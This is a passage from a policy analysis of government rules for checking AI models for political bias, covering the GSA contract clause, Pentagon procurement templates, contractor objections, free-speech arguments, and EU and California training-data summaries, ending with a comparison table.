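The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the federal government. Its contract clause goes further than M-26-04 by giving the government the right to test models itself. The agency published a draft in March 2026, revised it in June, and issued a final version that took effect on 19 October.

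The draft in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) contained both of the order's principles, including the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. It let the government run automated tests on the system "as deployed and configured for government users" at any time, to check for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". Contractors had to provide the tools for these tests, but the government didn't have to show them its questions or methods.

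Testing the deployed system is sensible because it covers the system prompt, any filters and any hidden text together, which a test through a developer's API may not. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them. The drawback is that a contractor can't tell whether it failed because of its model or a bad grader.

According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June draft required the government to reveal its benchmarks if it cited bias as its reason for acting against a contractor. That seems a reasonable compromise, because the government can write new questions if a secret benchmark loses some of its value once a contractor has seen it.

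The final GSA clause no longer bans partisan or ideological judgments. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The government keeps its right to run automated assessments, including for "unsolicited ideological content". The clause sets no passing score for that assessment, so a contractor can't know in advance what result would count as a failure.

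The government can suspend use of a model at any time. If it ends a contract for cause, the contractor is liable for decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the affected order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

Contractors must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias in a model's output. To follow this rule properly, they would have to run the same political test before and after every significant update, but the clause doesn't specify which test. A problem can also start and end well before the seven-day deadline. The instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 were live for only 16 hours.

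*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the clause covers chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature, and overrides conflicting terms in the vendor's own contracts. GSA planned to add the clause to its main government-wide purchasing schedule in November 2026.

The clause also gives a small advantage to fully open models, which it defines as those with public code, parameters and datasets, by not requiring contractors to pass its rules on foreign origin and control down to their developers. A model with only its weights published doesn't qualify. Unlike M-26-04, this exception distinguishes models whose training data outsiders can inspect from those whose data they can't, although it is about foreign control.

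### The Pentagon's templates

In January 2026, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) said that "responsible AI" meant AI free from "ideological tuning" that interferes with its answers. A post on LexBlog says the department also planned to demand contracts that permit "any lawful use" of a model, with no further limits from the vendor. The department's position therefore covers both political neutrality and a separate dispute over whether a developer may refuse military uses.

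The department's guidance of 20 October 2026 is less sweeping. As Harper reports, it makes compliance with the White House principles mandatory and supplies three templates. The first helps the office that needs the model choose which disclosures to request, the second lists what vendors are to submit with their bids, and the third provides contract wording. Each part of the department can adapt the templates to the risk of a particular purchase.

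Like M-26-04, the templates rely on documents from the vendor. Buyers can select disclosures that cover system prompts and the vendor's own bias tests, but the templates do not set a common test or pass mark, so two offices could buy the same chatbot on different evidence. The consequences of failure depend on the wording each office puts in its contract, within the limits of the order and M-26-04.

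### What the contractors objected to

Most of the objections to GSA's clause came from companies that sell or host models trained by others. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement represents firms that account for a significant share of sales under GSA contracts (*Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, 2026). It said contractors in such roles cannot "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's probabilistic system does, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

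The evidence on where political leaning comes from partly supports them. A reseller can't change a model's pre-training or most of its post-training, and may not know what they contained. But it can write the system prompt and test the answers, for instance with the paired requests that Anthropic published. It is therefore feasible to require a reseller to test what it sells, but not to make it guarantee the result.

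The draft would have made contractors pass its obligations on to whoever published an open model, even if the publisher had no relationship with the government and never saw its data. Nvidia argued that this would exclude open models from federal work, and that the obligations should apply to whoever handles the data.

Lawyers also objected to the vague standard. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* points out that the March draft gave no way to tell "ideological content" from a legitimate safety measure. Some state laws require companies to test AI systems for bias against demographic groups, and a federal official might treat the resulting adjustments as prohibited ideology. The federal government could then penalise a company for a correction that a state requires.

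In reply, GSA added protection for trade secrets, a limit on decommissioning costs, and written notice with a chance to fix problems before termination to its June draft, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). After more than 75 further comments, GSA removed most references to the "Unbiased AI Principles" from the final clause, limited subcontractor obligations to subcontractors that handle government data, and excluded AI that contractors use internally unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

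Not every change helped the contractors. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the contractor had dealt with the problem, but the final version doesn't say when a suspension must end. Will (2026) notes in *‘Hallelujah’* that the clause still requires documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request, even though it no longer lists them. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, welcomed the revision and said the changes reflect how "unworkable" the original requirement is, technically and contractually.

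"Unworkable" fairly describes a promise of model neutrality when the contract doesn't define neutrality and the tests in use disagree about what it means. The word is too strong for the narrower duties, because a vendor can disclose a system prompt, publish its results on paired requests, and report a large change in those results.

### The case for the rules and the free-speech objection

Vought presents the principles as a way to increase public trust in AI. Government chatbots may summarise laws, answer questions about benefits or help officials write reports. People who depend on an agency can't switch to a competitor, so they have good reason to want the agency to check its chatbots for political slant before using them. A large buyer can also obtain documents that researchers can't, such as unpublished system prompts.

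The main argument against the rules is that they let the party in power decide which views count as ideology. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that evaluating models for bias is worthwhile, but that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. An agency could use the phrase to reject a vendor over content it dislikes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thinks the final clause leaves less room for "political weaponization" than the drafts did, but still enough for an official to pressure a vendor.

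The objection applies to any administration. One government might call a paragraph on racial discrimination in housing ideological, and the next might say the same of a paragraph on the costs of rent control.

Defenders can answer that the government is only choosing what to buy. Nobody has a right to a federal contract, and an agency that wants neutral software is much like one that wants a neutral encyclopaedia for its library. M-26-04 expressly does not regulate how anyone outside government uses AI. A developer can still sell a progressive or conservative chatbot to everyone else.

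This answer is strongest when the government's version of a model is separate from the public one. The US Supreme Court has made a similar distinction for public funding. In 2013 it struck down a rule that required groups receiving money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule controlled what they said outside the funded programme. A special system prompt for government users affects only the product the government buys. But most developers train one model for all their customers, and GSA's final clause covers how a contractor designs, trains and configures a model. If a developer changed its training to keep a federal contract, the public would get the changed model too.

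The government could weaken the objection considerably by limiting its political requirements to configuration, disclosure and published tests. Publishing the tests would make them easier to train for, but agencies could release old questions each year and replace them with new ones. Outsiders could then see whether the government had applied the same standard when marking down answers from both sides.

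### Public summaries of training data

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Developers name the large public datasets they used and describe licensed, user and synthetic data more generally. For text they collected with their own crawlers, they list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The requirement is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. Developers that break it can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

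A list of domains helps readers find known sources, such as a Pravda site or a party newspaper. It is much less useful for estimating political balance, because it doesn't give the amount of text from each domain. If one developer used 100,000 pages from a left-leaning newspaper and 10,000 from a right-leaning one, and another did the reverse, both summaries could list the same two newspapers.

The template is just as vague about size. Its middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the Olmo 3 corpus would fall into the same band as one several thousand times smaller. The list of domains also leaves out smaller sites, including many of the blogs and online communities that supply much of the right-leaning text, so anyone who judged the corpus's political balance from the list alone could easily get it wrong.

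If a developer names an open dataset, outsiders can download it and measure its political content. They would still not know which documents the developer filtered out or how often it repeated the rest during training.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires less detail about websites. Developers of generative AI systems must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the types of data, a rough number of data points, whether they used synthetic data, and how they cleaned or modified the data. A developer could report trillions of tokens of public web text without naming a single newspaper, and nobody could calculate a left-to-right ratio from that summary.

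Either kind of summary would be far more useful for political vetting if the developer also ran a published classifier on a random sample of 200,000 documents and reported the counts, along with the classifier's precision and recall for each side. This would cost about $100 and reveal none of the underlying text.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Layer checked | Method | Standard | Evidence of compliance |
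|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: TC260-003 and GB/T 45654 | Training data, users' messages and answers | Sampling, filters and question banks | No more than 5% forbidden content per source; 96% and 98% clean data; 90% clean answers; limits on refusals | Company or third-party assessment, with records |
| US: M-26-04 | Vendor's documents; prompts and bias tests if the agency asks | Review by the agency and reports from users | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, with no pass mark | Model cards, policies and optional test results |
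| US: GSA clause | Answers, plus documents on request | Automated tests by the government | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy, with no pass mark | Test results, documents and notices of changes |
| US: Pentagon guidance | Documents that the buyer selects | Templates for bids and contracts | Same two principles as M-26-04 | Documents in the vendor's bid |
| EU template | Training data | Publication | Completed summary, with no political measure | Public summary |
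| California: AB 2013 | Training data | Publication | Listed disclosures, with no political measure | Page on the developer's website |

Of these rules, only China's set numerical limits, which was possible because its government decides which political content is forbidden. A country that wants its models to be neutral between parties can use the same sampling method, but it can't rely on a government list of forbidden content. It would need a definition of political leaning that both sides accept, and reviewers from both sides who apply it in the same way.

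American and Chinese rules can also conflict when applied to the same model. M-26-04 lets agencies ask whether a developer has modified a model to comply with another government's regulations, which would include any changes a Chinese company made to meet GB/T 45654. An answer about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 that met the American standard of historical accuracy could count in China as harming the national image. A developer selling in both countries would probably need two configurations, and a buyer would learn very little about one from an assessment of the other.
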